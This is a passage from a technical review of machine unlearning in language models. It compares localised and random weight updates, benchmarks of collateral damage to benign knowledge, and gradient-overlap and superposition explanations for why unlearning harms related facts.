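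The tests also measure different things. Lee and colleagues did not retrain their models after unlearning, so they could not tell whether the random run had removed a fact or only cancelled it. The choice of site could affect how easily the fact returns without changing the trade-off curve. This would make the two sets of results compatible, but LACUNA doesn't establish it, because its relearning results lack the same control.

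Retain data could hide or create differences between sites. Including a loss on the retain set can repair damage to the model's performance on those examples during unlearning. Lee and colleagues left retain data out because they found that it shifted every run towards good retention and weaker forgetting, and because developers may not have access to it. Their result might therefore not hold for methods that use a retain set, as most do in practice.

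The planted weights also differed in what else they contained. Lee and colleagues had trained the retained authors into all the weights before planting the forget set. The oracle site and the random site therefore each held a similar share of what the model knew about those authors, so confining the update to the oracle site could do little to protect that knowledge. In LACUNA, the retained people's data had never changed the forget groups' weights, which is much closer to the separation that localisation researchers hope to find. If Lee and colleagues had also given the retained authors their own value vectors, confining the update to the oracle site might have worked better.

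LACUNA also makes retention easier because its forget and retain questions always cover different kinds of data, such as email addresses to forget and licence numbers to keep. Boglioni and colleagues chose this design because some methods performed badly when both sets covered the same kind. A model could therefore stop answering all questions about email addresses without lowering its score on the retain set. That score omits other people's email addresses, which are the benign facts most similar to the forgotten ones.

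A direct test would apply gradient difference to the forget groups' weights in one copy of a LACUNA model and to an equally large random set of weights in another, then retrain both copies. This would show whether targeting the storage site makes removal last longer.

### Choosing where to update

The best place to change a fact may not be the place that stores it. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in an added LoRA module. Their localiser distinguished between the two storage sites with an AUC of 0.981. They then used NPO to try to remove 36 facts at each site, with about 6 million adjustable weights each time, and scored each attempt as forgetting minus damage to other knowledge.

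Updating the LoRA module gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. The place that stored the fact was the better place to update for only 17 of the 36 (47%). That rate follows almost automatically from the first result. If each place stored half the facts and updating LoRA was nearly always better, the storage site would be the better place to update about half the time. The experiment shows that some weights are much easier to adjust than others, and that this can matter more than knowing the storage site. Unlike Lee and colleagues' work, it does not compare two sites of the same kind.

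Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the update itself. For each value vector, they use gradients to estimate what one unlearning step restricted to that vector would do to four sets of examples. The score is

(F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

where F is the predicted forgetting, R the damage to the retain set, P the damage to other behaviour they want to protect, and N the change on neutral examples. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a vector has F = 8, R = 6, P = 1 and N = 1. Ignoring ε, it scores 2. Another with F = 5, R = 1, P = 2 and N = 1 scores 3, so it ranks higher despite contributing less to forgetting.

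On a dataset derived from TOFU, this method had only a small lead over random selection. Random selection ranked third among the ten other methods, behind two that use gradients, and WAGLE ranked last. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that random selection is hard to beat. But random selection ranked much lower on the 7-billion-weight LACUNA model, coming ninth out of ten with NPO and last with SimNPO. MemFlex came second with NPO and first with SimNPO.

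The localisers' success on LACUNA does not clearly show that they found the storage site. Qian and colleagues selected whole value vectors and did not use the true mask. LACUNA scatters each group's weights at random, so every value vector contains roughly the same proportion of them. No selection of value vectors could therefore match the mask well. The better methods may have picked vectors that the forget prompts activate strongly, where training would have made the largest changes, or vectors that were easy to alter.

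The rankings also depend on the unlearning objective. On the same model and data, a method based on causal effects ranked first with NPO but eighth with SimNPO. When Qian and colleagues used their own score to choose value vectors for each objective on the TOFU-derived data, only about 14% of the vectors chosen for either objective were chosen for both. A localiser that uses only the fact would select the same weights for both objectives. Their method was not reliably best either. With gradient difference, several alternatives beat it on average across the four kinds of data, mainly because of the results on birth cities, and whether it beat the best of them depended on the random seeds.

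### Injected and pretrained knowledge

All these experiments planted facts by training a model that already had most of its knowledge. A fact from the original training may be harder to remove because the model learned it together with everything else. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to define this difference precisely. They study models that take images as well as text, but the argument applies to any trained network.

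For a fact added by fine-tuning, the original weights provide a solution that costs nothing. They do not contain the fact, and they contain all the knowledge the model had before. For a fact already in the original weights θ₀, unlearning has to move somewhere new. Let δ be the change in the weights and γ the amount by which the model's score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall. The proof makes three assumptions about weights near θ₀:

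1. Moving a distance ‖δ‖ changes the score on the unwanted knowledge by at most K‖δ‖. Forgetting therefore needs a move of at least γ/K.
2. The retained knowledge is close to its best. To a first approximation, a move can improve it by at most ε₀‖δ‖, where ε₀ is small.
3. Every move also reduces the retained score by at least (μ/2)‖δ‖², whatever its direction.

The retention cost is then at least (μ/2)‖δ‖² − ε₀‖δ‖. Substituting the shortest move that achieves forgetting gives

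cost ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

which is above zero if ε₀ is less than μγ/(2K). For instance, with γ = 1, K = 2, μ = 4 and ε₀ = 0.2, the weights must move by at least 0.5 and the cost is at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which rules out any direction in which the weights could move without harming retained knowledge. Localised unlearning is an attempt to find such directions. AlphaEdit's null space, for example, is supposed to consist of them. If they exist for a given fact, the assumption is false and the bound no longer applies. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and describe their result as conditional.

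The half of the argument about fine-tuned facts doesn't need these assumptions, but it shows only that a solution without side effects exists. A developer who had kept the original weights could restore them, but would lose everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. Without those weights, unlearning methods have to search for a solution, and the oracle runs on TOFU show that they can miss it even when given the exact storage location.

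Chew and colleagues also compared the two kinds of knowledge by teaching two models about fictitious people and landmarks, then applying NPO with the same settings to these and to real ones. Performance on the fictitious ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight unlearning methods, some of which removed little knowledge or ruined the model. Slower forgetting doesn't show that removing real knowledge is more harmful, because a higher learning rate might speed it up without extra damage. All the training used LoRA modules, so updating the full model might give different results.

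On their benchmark of real people, landmarks, cars and fruit, gradient difference (the objective LACUNA's oracle uses) had the best overall balance of nine methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On multiple-choice questions about new images, it reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 4.3% on the forgotten concepts, but also from 72.3% to 48.5% on the retained ones. In LACUNA, the oracle kept every token of the retained answers correct in the original wording. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but planted data stored in its own weights is clearly an easier case.

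### What a planted site can stand in for

Planted facts favour localisation, because the experimenter knows that an update at the right site could remove them completely, so it is striking that Lee and colleagues' oracle gained nothing on the trade-off curve. However, their random sites may differ from natural ones in a way that matters. Both sets of value vectors were spread over the whole model, so each included layers that look up facts and layers that extract answers. The experiment therefore cannot show whether it is better to change lookup than extraction, the choice Guo and colleagues studied.

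Boglioni and colleagues recognise that storage sites in ordinary models might be less separate than LACUNA's, and that these models may not store memories in any small set of weights. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found identifiable sites for some concepts in ordinary models, but their ConceptVectors benchmark probably covers the easiest cases.

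Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights from the start, an idea that gradient routing puts into practice. LACUNA is a better guide to that situation than to ordinary unlearning. Developers would know the site because they had chosen it, and they could separate the data they expect to delete from the data they want to keep. But they would have to decide before training what might need deleting.

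## Which benign facts does unlearning damage?

An explanation of side effects based on shared mechanisms has to account for which benign facts an update damages. Researchers can identify these facts without looking inside the model, by testing it on material that ranges from closely related to the forget set to unrelated. The damage is usually worst on closely related material and declines as the material becomes less related, but some methods also damage seemingly unrelated topics.

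### Questions at graded distances

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this decline for hazardous biology. They started from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and generated new questions in three steps.

1. A language model named the main topic of each WMDP-Bio question, such as *Bacillus anthracis* for a question about anthrax toxin. This gave 584 topics.
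2. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 most similar articles in English Wikipedia. It compared their embeddings, which are vectors that a separate text model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The language model listed facts from each article and turned them into five multiple-choice questions.

This produced 352,961 different questions. For influenza B virus, the ten closest articles include influenza A virus. Rhinovirus ranks between 50th and 100th, herd immunity ranks between 250th and 500th, and articles beyond 500th are mostly unrelated. Crowd workers broadly agreed with these rankings. They identified the closer article 85–97% of the time when comparing one of the closest ten with a distant one, but did no better than chance when comparing two distant articles.

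Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method. The original model's accuracy was high at every distance from the unlearned topics. All the unlearned models lost the most accuracy near those topics, and nearly all did better further away, but by different amounts. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. RR, which redirects the model's internal vectors on the subject, left accuracy on distant topics close to its original level. Gradient difference and TAR, which trains the model to resist relearning, did severe damage at every distance.

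The curves for ELM were almost identical on Llama-3, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, so the team attributes their shape to the method rather than the model. The team makes the same claim for RMU, but lists only one additional model it tested.

The results may overstate the damage to distant topics, because the methods unlearn all the hazardous topics at once. An article might rank 900th in closeness to one hazardous topic and third to another, so damage from unlearning the second could be counted as distant damage from the first. Each question counts at nearly eight different distances on average.

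The unlearned models also did much better on questions about the closest articles than on the original WMDP-Bio questions. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. Part of the gap might come from the fact that C is the correct answer to 44.1% of the new questions. A model that had lost the knowledge and always chose C would score about 44% on them, compared with 25% on a balanced four-option test.

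### Facts that appear in both forget and retain documents

A newspaper might ask a developer to remove an article whose main facts also appear on Wikipedia. The model should then lose only what it learned from that article alone. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to test this. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as interviews and lists. Sixty appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear nowhere else.

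The team trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents, then used nine methods to try to remove one of them. The table shows four of these methods, along with a model that was not trained on that document. The first three score columns measure how closely the model's answers match the wording of the correct ones, and the last is an average over six general tests.

| Model | Only in the forgotten document | In all five documents | Only in retained documents | General tests |
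|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Never saw the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forgotten document and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model.

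Relative to the model that never saw the document, eight of the nine methods damaged shared knowledge more than knowledge found only in retained documents. RMU reduced both by about 25%. Damage to shared facts is unsurprising because the forgotten document states them, so the update acts on them directly. The scores for retained documents are better evidence of side effects. They fell by 18–40%, compared with at most 12% on the general tests, although no method was meant to remove the professors in those documents. These professors closely resemble the forgotten ones because Jeung and colleagues described them all using the same 20 attributes.

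The size of these losses depends on the stopping rule. Each run continued until the score for retained documents fell below 70, so every method did considerable damage before its run stopped. The experiment therefore shows where the damage occurs, but not how much of it is unavoidable.

### Losses that general tests miss

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for damage that standard benchmarks do not detect. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set does not contain the answer.

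The researchers first generated harmless questions from keywords in the forget set. For example, if a forget text explained how to mix an explosive, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. They then used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless response.

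| Method | Keyword questions scoring 1 | Searched-for questions scoring 1 | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers. Before unlearning, none of the keyword questions received a score of 1.

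Ko and colleagues kept the searched-for questions only if they had produced a very bad answer, so the 98.7% figure (74 of 75 questions) does not estimate how often the RMU model fails. For RMU, these questions were also similar in meaning to the keyword questions, so they provide little evidence of damage far from biology. The keyword questions are the better guide because the team wrote them without using the unlearned model's answers.

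Multiple-choice tests may miss some of this damage because the model only has to select an answer. LLMU lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, which grades written answers, from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 10, but lowered its score on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, by only 2.3 points.

Ko and colleagues tried two ways to fix the LLMU model's failures on benign questions. They first trained the model on the questions it had failed. This restored its answers to the keyword questions, but harmful answers also returned, at a rate of 10% or 90% depending on the loss function. They also added failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again from the original model. Over three rounds this kept harmful answers at zero, but 87–95% of the questions found in each new search still received the lowest score. They conclude that researchers need to predict which benign knowledge is at risk before unlearning.

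Damage can also depend on what else is in the prompt. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU, but only 29.4% when a WMDP question came before each MMLU question. Some of this drop may be ordinary distraction, which could affect the original model too. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced nonsense when a short preface about biosecurity came before the question. The model still had the fact but failed to use it in that context, so a test with only plain questions would have missed the problem.

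### Similarity of form

Benign questions can resemble the forget set in wording as well as subject. In an example from *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025), unlearning the answer to "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" might damage the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?". Varchi was a sixteenth-century Italian historian, so the two questions share little except their form. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, argue that similar wording may matter more than a shared subject or a link between the people.

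This might explain why some methods performed badly in LACUNA when the forget and retain questions covered the same kind of personal data about unrelated people. The questions had the same form, which a similarity measure based only on subject matter would miss.

### Measuring damage across 100 forget sets

RippleBench covers many topics, but they all belong to one area that the methods unlearned together. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, instead varied the forget set. They used sentence embeddings to group Wikipedia passages into 10 subject domains, and drew 10 forget sets of 50 passages from each domain. They then unlearned each set on its own, in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

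They used three unlearning algorithms: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL lowers the model's scores for the words it should forget, then trains the model to match the resulting predictions. For each unlearned model, they divided its perplexity on a passage by the original model's. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a higher ratio means the unlearned model predicts the passage less well.

With gradient ascent on Llama, the average ratio was 5.20 for the forget set, 3.80 for other passages in the same domain and 2.42 for passages in other domains. The order was the same for both models and all three algorithms, but the amount of damage varied greatly. Gradient ascent on Qwen gave a ratio of 12.85 for the forget set, while NPO and UNDIAL gave only 1.05 to 1.65. Those two algorithms did much less damage outside the forget set, but they also caused much less forgetting.

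A model's perplexity can rise without the model losing facts, so Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and used them to test the Llama models that had undergone gradient ascent.

| Source of the questions | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same domain | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other domains | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

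The accuracy losses follow the same order as the perplexity ratios. However, the drop in the same domain was less than one percentage point larger than the drop in other domains, which is weak evidence of a real difference. The models still answered more than half the forget-set questions correctly, so a fivefold increase in perplexity did not mean they had lost most of the facts.

### Predicting the damage from the text

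Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before unlearning. To compare updates of different strengths, they defined a damage ratio for each pair of a forget set f and an evaluation set e:

damage ratio = log(perplexity of e after / before) / log(perplexity of f after / before)

A ratio of 0 means that unlearning did not affect the evaluation set, and a ratio of 1 means that it damaged the evaluation set as much as the forget set. For example, the averages for gradient ascent on Llama give a ratio of log 3.80 / log 5.20 = 0.81 for same-domain text and 0.54 for text from other domains.

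The damage ratio is sensitive to small changes when the update causes little forgetting. If perplexity rises by only 5% on the forget set, a 3% rise on the evaluation set gives a ratio of 0.61, and a 4% rise gives 0.80.

The predictor uses 80 features, mostly simple text statistics and measurements of sentence embeddings. Some describe the forget set or the evaluation set alone, such as the length and variety of its passages, and others compare the two. None of the features use gradients or results from unlearned models. Su and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor for each model and algorithm: ridge regression (a linear method) and two methods based on decision trees.

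They repeatedly trained the predictors on forget sets from eight of nine domains and used them to predict the damage caused by forget sets from the ninth. They kept a tenth domain for a final test. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The last column uses the kind of predictor that did best on the nine domains, since a developer could not know in advance which kind would do best on a new domain.

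| Model and algorithm | Nine domains, best predictor | Tenth domain, best predictor | Tenth domain, predictor chosen on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Even in the last column, the predictors explained at least half of the variation in damage. They worked best for UNDIAL and worst for NPO. The unstable damage ratio might contribute to the poor results for NPO, but it cannot fully explain them, because UNDIAL's effects on the forget set were similarly small. The choice of predictor also mattered a great deal in some cases. For gradient ascent on Qwen, one tree-based method fell from 0.87 on the nine domains to 0.26 on the tenth.

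These scores may partly reflect how easily each domain is damaged, as well as similarity. The tests held out the forget sets from a domain, but the predictor could still have seen the same evaluation sets in training, paired with other forget sets. Some domains were more easily damaged than others, so the predictor could have gained accuracy by recognising material from those domains.

### Which features mattered

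The strongest single feature in the ridge regression was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the evaluation set, with greater distance predicting less damage. Damage also tended to be greater when the passages in the forget set were very similar to one another.

The other coefficients are hard to interpret one by one because many of the features measure nearly the same thing. For example, variation in the forget passages' length had a positive coefficient when measured in characters and a negative one when measured in words.

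Su and colleagues also trained predictors for Llama using only the relationship between the average embeddings. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictor puts all the pairs in the right order of damage. It was 0.43 for gradient ascent (0.54 with all 80 features), 0.35 for NPO (0.56 with all features) and 0.60 for UNDIAL (0.59 with all features). Average embeddings therefore contain much of the useful information, and for UNDIAL apparently all of it. But they also report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL with all the features, and do not explain why this comparison gives 0.59, so it is uncertain exactly how much the other features help.

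### The baseline for an internal measure

Content similarity is already a strong predictor of side effects and takes little compute to calculate. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), *GONE* (2026) and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) find a similar pattern using distance in a model's own representation space, but facts about similar subjects are likely to have similar internal vectors. A correlation between internal overlap and damage could therefore arise because both reflect content similarity.

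A measure of mechanism overlap is useful for prediction only if it improves on content similarity. Hase and colleagues made a similar comparison for causal tracing when they calculated how much the tracing scores explained beyond the choice of layer. A researcher could do the same here by fitting one predictor to the text features alone and another to the text features plus the overlap measure, then testing both on new forget sets.

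Predictions of damage probably have the most room for improvement on individual facts. Su and colleagues predict average damage to whole sets of passages, which does not show that text features can identify which facts are at risk. After unlearning facts about Michael Jordan, a model might lose one basketball player's sport but retain another's, even if descriptions of the two players are equally similar to descriptions of Jordan.

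## Why would shared mechanisms carry damage to benign facts?

An unlearning update changes weights that benign facts also use. Whether the update damages a benign fact depends both on how many weights that fact shares with the forgotten facts and on how those weights change. For one small step of gradient ascent, a short calculation estimates the damage.

### One step of gradient ascent

Let g_f be the gradient of the forget loss and g_b the gradient of a benign fact's loss. Each is a list with one number per weight. A step of gradient ascent adds ηg_f to the weights, where η is the step size. When the weights change by a small amount, any loss changes by approximately the dot product of its gradient with that change. Therefore

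change in forget loss ≈ η (g_f · g_f)

change in benign loss ≈ η (g_f · g_b)

If a mask restricts the update, only the selected weights enter these sums.

Suppose a model has three weights, with g_f = (3, 1, 2) and g_b = (2, −1, 0). The two facts share weights 1 and 2, and only the forgotten fact uses weight 3.

| Weights the update may change | Change in forget loss | Change in benign loss |
|---|---|---|
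| 1, 2 and 3 | +14η | +5η |
| 2 and 3 | +5η | −1η |
| 3 only | +4η | 0 |

All of the harm to the benign fact comes from weight 1, where both gradients are positive. At weight 2 the gradients have opposite signs, so the change that makes the forgotten fact less likely makes the benign fact more likely. Two facts can therefore share a weight without harm, so counting the weights they share would not predict the damage.

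Avoiding shared weights also reduces forgetting. Updating weight 3 alone does no harm but achieves only 4/14 of the original effect. A step 3.5 times as large would restore the full effect, but it would move the weights almost twice as far as the full update does, and the approximation gets less accurate the farther the weights move.

Gradient similarity, the cosine between the two gradients, is 5/(√14 × √5) ≈ 0.60 here. The estimated harm equals this cosine multiplied by the step size and the lengths of both gradients. Unlearning can therefore damage two benign facts by different amounts even if they have the same gradient similarity.

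### How much forgetting is possible without harm

A mask is only one way to avoid the harm. Moving the weights by η(1, 2, 2) changes all three weights and raises the forget loss by 9η, but leaves the benign loss unchanged to a first approximation, because (1, 2, 2) · (2, −1, 0) = 0.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out the limit of this approach. They consider all updates up to a fixed length and ask when one can raise the forget loss by a required amount without raising the retain loss. For a cosine of zero or more, their result implies that the largest harmless increase, as a share of what an unrestricted update could achieve, is

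√(1 − cosine²)

In the example this is 80%. It is 44% for a cosine of 0.9, 95% for 0.3, and 100% for 0. A moderate overlap therefore leaves plenty of room for a careful update, at least for one step. However, this result uses the average gradient of the retain set, so an update can satisfy it while harming some benign facts and improving others.

Chen and colleagues also found that the forget and retain gradients overlap more when the two sets have similar content. On Llama-2-7B, the dot product of the two gradients was about 50% larger when the retain set included paraphrases of the forgotten material.

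### Rank-one edits

ROME doesn't take gradient steps on the weights, but a similar formula describes its side effects. Its edit changes the value that an MLP layer returns for the edited key k₁ by r. Applying the same edit to a benign key k_b gives

change in benign value = r × (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k_b) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

where C is the covariance of the keys, as before. Hu and colleagues interpret the fraction as the overlap between the keys after whitening, a rescaling that makes the keys vary equally in every direction. If the two whitened keys have the same length, the fraction is their cosine.

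Suppose an edit changes one person's native language from Russian to French. If another Russian speaker's whitened key has a cosine of 0.9 with the edited one, that speaker's value receives 90% of the same change, so the model may well answer "French" for that person too. With a cosine of 0.3 the value receives 30% of the change, which might leave the answer intact, and with a cosine of 0 it does not change.

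When the whitened keys differ in length, the interference depends on which fact is edited. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an edit to Mac OS X 10.1 would pass on 94% of its change to Windows 8.1, compared with 82% in the other direction.

### Superposition

We might expect facts about similar subjects to have similar keys, but the keys of unrelated facts can overlap too. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with three neurons can represent three features in perpendicular directions, but if it has to represent six, some of the directions must overlap. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for very many nearly perpendicular directions, so most overlaps can be small, but they are unlikely to be exactly zero.

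Hu and colleagues looked for such overlaps by calculating the fraction above for every pair of 128 CounterFact facts, using the keys at the subject's last token. They found overlap between different facts in every layer of all 11 models they studied. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. The values tended to be closer to zero in larger models.

In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs of facts had an overlap of 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13. One of the seven pairs was the native languages of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues attribute these overlaps to closely related knowledge, and say that editing Mayakovsky's language in this layer would also change Bukovsky's.

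Spelling is a simpler explanation. In all seven pairs, the two subjects end in the same letters or digits, as in "Mayakovsky" and "Bukovsky" or "10.1" and "8.1", so they probably share a last token. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so its first MLP layer receives no information about earlier tokens. Two subjects with the same last token therefore have the same key in that layer, whatever the model knows about them. An edit there would affect both, but ROME normally edits later layers, where the model has already combined the parts of the name.

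Small overlaps can still matter after many edits, because the changes to a benign value add up. Hu and colleagues argue that the interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. That would be true if the changes all pointed the same way. With an overlap of 0.01, 1,000 edits of equal size would then move a benign value ten times as far as one edit moves its target. If the changes pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be about 0.3 times the size of one edit. The overlaps Hu and colleagues measured average about zero, so some cancellation seems likely.

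### Gradient ascent compared with retraining

Polina Dolgova and Sebastian Stich, in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analyse many steps of gradient ascent in linear regression. Here the model's prediction is the dot product of its weights with a list of numbers x that describes the example. They remove one training example, x_f, and run gradient ascent on it. For a retained example x_q, they then compare the squared error with that of a model retrained without x_f. With a large training set, the average extra error is approximately

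(x_q · x_f)² × c × σ²

where σ² is the amount of noise in the data. The factor c depends on the step size, the number of steps and the length of x_f, but is the same for every retained example.

Every ascent step adds a multiple of x_f to the weights, so the prediction for x_q changes in proportion to x_q · x_f. If every example has length 1, the extra error is nine times as large for an example whose cosine with x_f is 0.9 as for one whose cosine is 0.3, and it is almost zero for an example whose cosine is 0. The damage also accelerates. With a step size of 0.05, c is about 2.5 after 10 steps and 33 after 20.

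The overlap is squared, so a negative value does as much harm as a positive one of the same size, but in the three-weight example a negative product helped the benign fact. The results differ because Dolgova and Stich average over the noise in the data. The trained model is about as likely to err in the same direction on the two examples as in opposite directions, so the first-order gains and losses nearly cancel. This leaves a second-order effect that always increases the error. A measure of overlap that treats negative values as safe might therefore work for a short update but fail for a long one.

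Retraining without the forget set can also change answers close to it, so the unlearned model should be compared with a retrained one. If a model recognised an unusual couch only because its training data included a similar one, it should lose that ability when the similar example is removed. Dolgova and Stich count only the damage that retraining would not have caused.

They tested the idea on image classifiers. In one experiment, they removed half of the couch images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Influence unlearning, one of the methods below, uses approximate second derivatives to estimate the effect of removing examples. Random labelling trains the model to give the removed images arbitrary labels.

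| Model | All retained images | Retained couches | Couches in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% |
| Random labelling | 94.6% | 88.2% | 50.2% |

Gradient ascent reduced accuracy by only 1.3 points across the retained images but by 33.1 points on the retained couches. Influence unlearning looked almost perfect on average but still lost 25 points on couches. More generally, the more similar an image's internal vector was to those of the removed images, the further accuracy and the model's confidence in the right answer fell below the retrained model's. Even one step of gradient ascent, where the one-step formula should work best, reduced accuracy most among the most similar images.

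The experiments do not show whether shared mechanisms or similar content caused the damage, since the images most similar to the removed couches are presumably other couches. *What Should LLMs Forget* found the same pattern in a language model, but it compares the unlearned model's answers with the original model's, not with those of a model retrained without the removed data. Some of the change might therefore have occurred after retraining too.

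### Larger steps and changing gradients

Real unlearning runs take many steps, and the one-step formula leaves out the curvature of the loss. If the benign loss curves upwards with a second derivative of 4 in every direction, the earlier update that changes only weights 2 and 3 changes the benign loss by −η + 10η², where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.05, the loss falls by 0.025, which is the direction the gradients predict. With a step size of 0.2, it rises by 0.2.

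*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) derives a limit on the step size. Below this limit, the alignment between an update and a gradient reliably predicts whether the loss will rise or fall. The limit is proportional to the alignment, so predictions are least reliable for benign facts that overlap only slightly with the update, which may be most of the facts a model has learned.

Chen and colleagues had this problem with Llama-2-7B. One version of their method chooses updates that should improve the retain loss under the linear approximation, but the loss actually got slightly worse. Lowering the learning rate fixed this.

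Gradients also change during unlearning. On CIFAR-10, a similar image dataset with ten classes, Chen and colleagues found that the dot product between the forget and retain gradients increased over 25 passes through the data. Overlap measured before unlearning may therefore underestimate the risk of damage later in the run. The regression proof avoids this problem because its descriptions of the examples never change, whereas updating a neural network changes the internal vectors that later layers depend on.

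The gradient overlap between two facts also depends on the model's training history. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports cosines of 0.990 and 0.999 between forget and retain gradients in two networks that had not yet grokked, meaning that they had fitted their training data but had not yet begun to generalise. The cosines were lower after grokking, although the data were the same.

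### Updates that do not follow the forget gradient

The optimiser can change which facts are at risk. Many researchers train with Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, so the three-weight update becomes η(1, 1, 1). The forget loss then rises by 6η and the benign loss by η. The benign increase is now 17% of the forget increase, down from 36%, although the facts and their gradients are the same.

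A loss on the retain set changes the direction further. Gradient difference moves the weights by η(g_f − g_r), where g_r is the retain gradient, if it gives the two losses equal weight. The benign loss therefore changes by

η (g_f · g_b − g_r · g_b)

Suppose g_r is (1, −1, 0). Its dot product with the benign gradient is 3, so the harm falls from 5η to 2η, while forgetting falls only from 14η to 12η. This repair helps benign facts that resemble the retain examples, but not those that resemble only the forget set. So a fact that overlaps strongly with the forget set could still be preserved because the retain set contained a similar fact.

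Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, show that retain training changes which measure of overlap is appropriate. They calculate where several unlearning methods eventually settle in linear regression, and how far each one's predictions then are from those of a retrained model. With pure gradient ascent, the effect of the forget examples on another example depends on their ordinary dot products with it. With gradient difference and NPO, both of which include retain training in this analysis, it depends on

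x_bᵀ H⁻¹ x_f

where H is the covariance of the retained examples plus a small constant along the diagonal. H⁻¹ plays the same part as C⁻¹ in ROME, because training on the retained examples resists changes along the directions that many of them use.

In small image classifiers, a version of this formula predicted changes in the retained outputs well for gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, but not usefully for pure gradient ascent. In the successful tests, Zhao and colleagues started from a retrained model, so unlearning stayed very close to it. A developer would start from the original model, and Zhao and colleagues show that unlearning can then settle at a different solution, where the formula fails.

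Retain training may also repair only the examples it includes. Dolgova and Stich prove this for random labelling in logistic regression when the model can fit every training example exactly. If training also uses the full retain set and runs to completion, the model agrees with a retrained one on every retained example but can still differ on a new one. The difference depends on the part of the new example that lies along the forgotten ones. Most of a language model's benign facts are outside the retain set, so the same could happen to them.

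### Why equal damage can have different results

These formulas estimate changes in losses or internal values, but a user notices whether the model still gives the right answer. That also depends on the fact's margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. The model changes its answer when the margin falls below zero.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and an update reduces the margin of fact A by 3 and that of fact B by 2:

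| Fact | Margin | Probability of the correct answer | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 → 1 | 98% → 73% | 0.30 |
| B | 1 → −1 | 73% → 27% | 1.00 |

Fact A's margin fell further, but the model gets only fact B wrong. Even if mechanism overlap perfectly determined how far each margin fell, we would wrongly predict from it that the model loses fact A.

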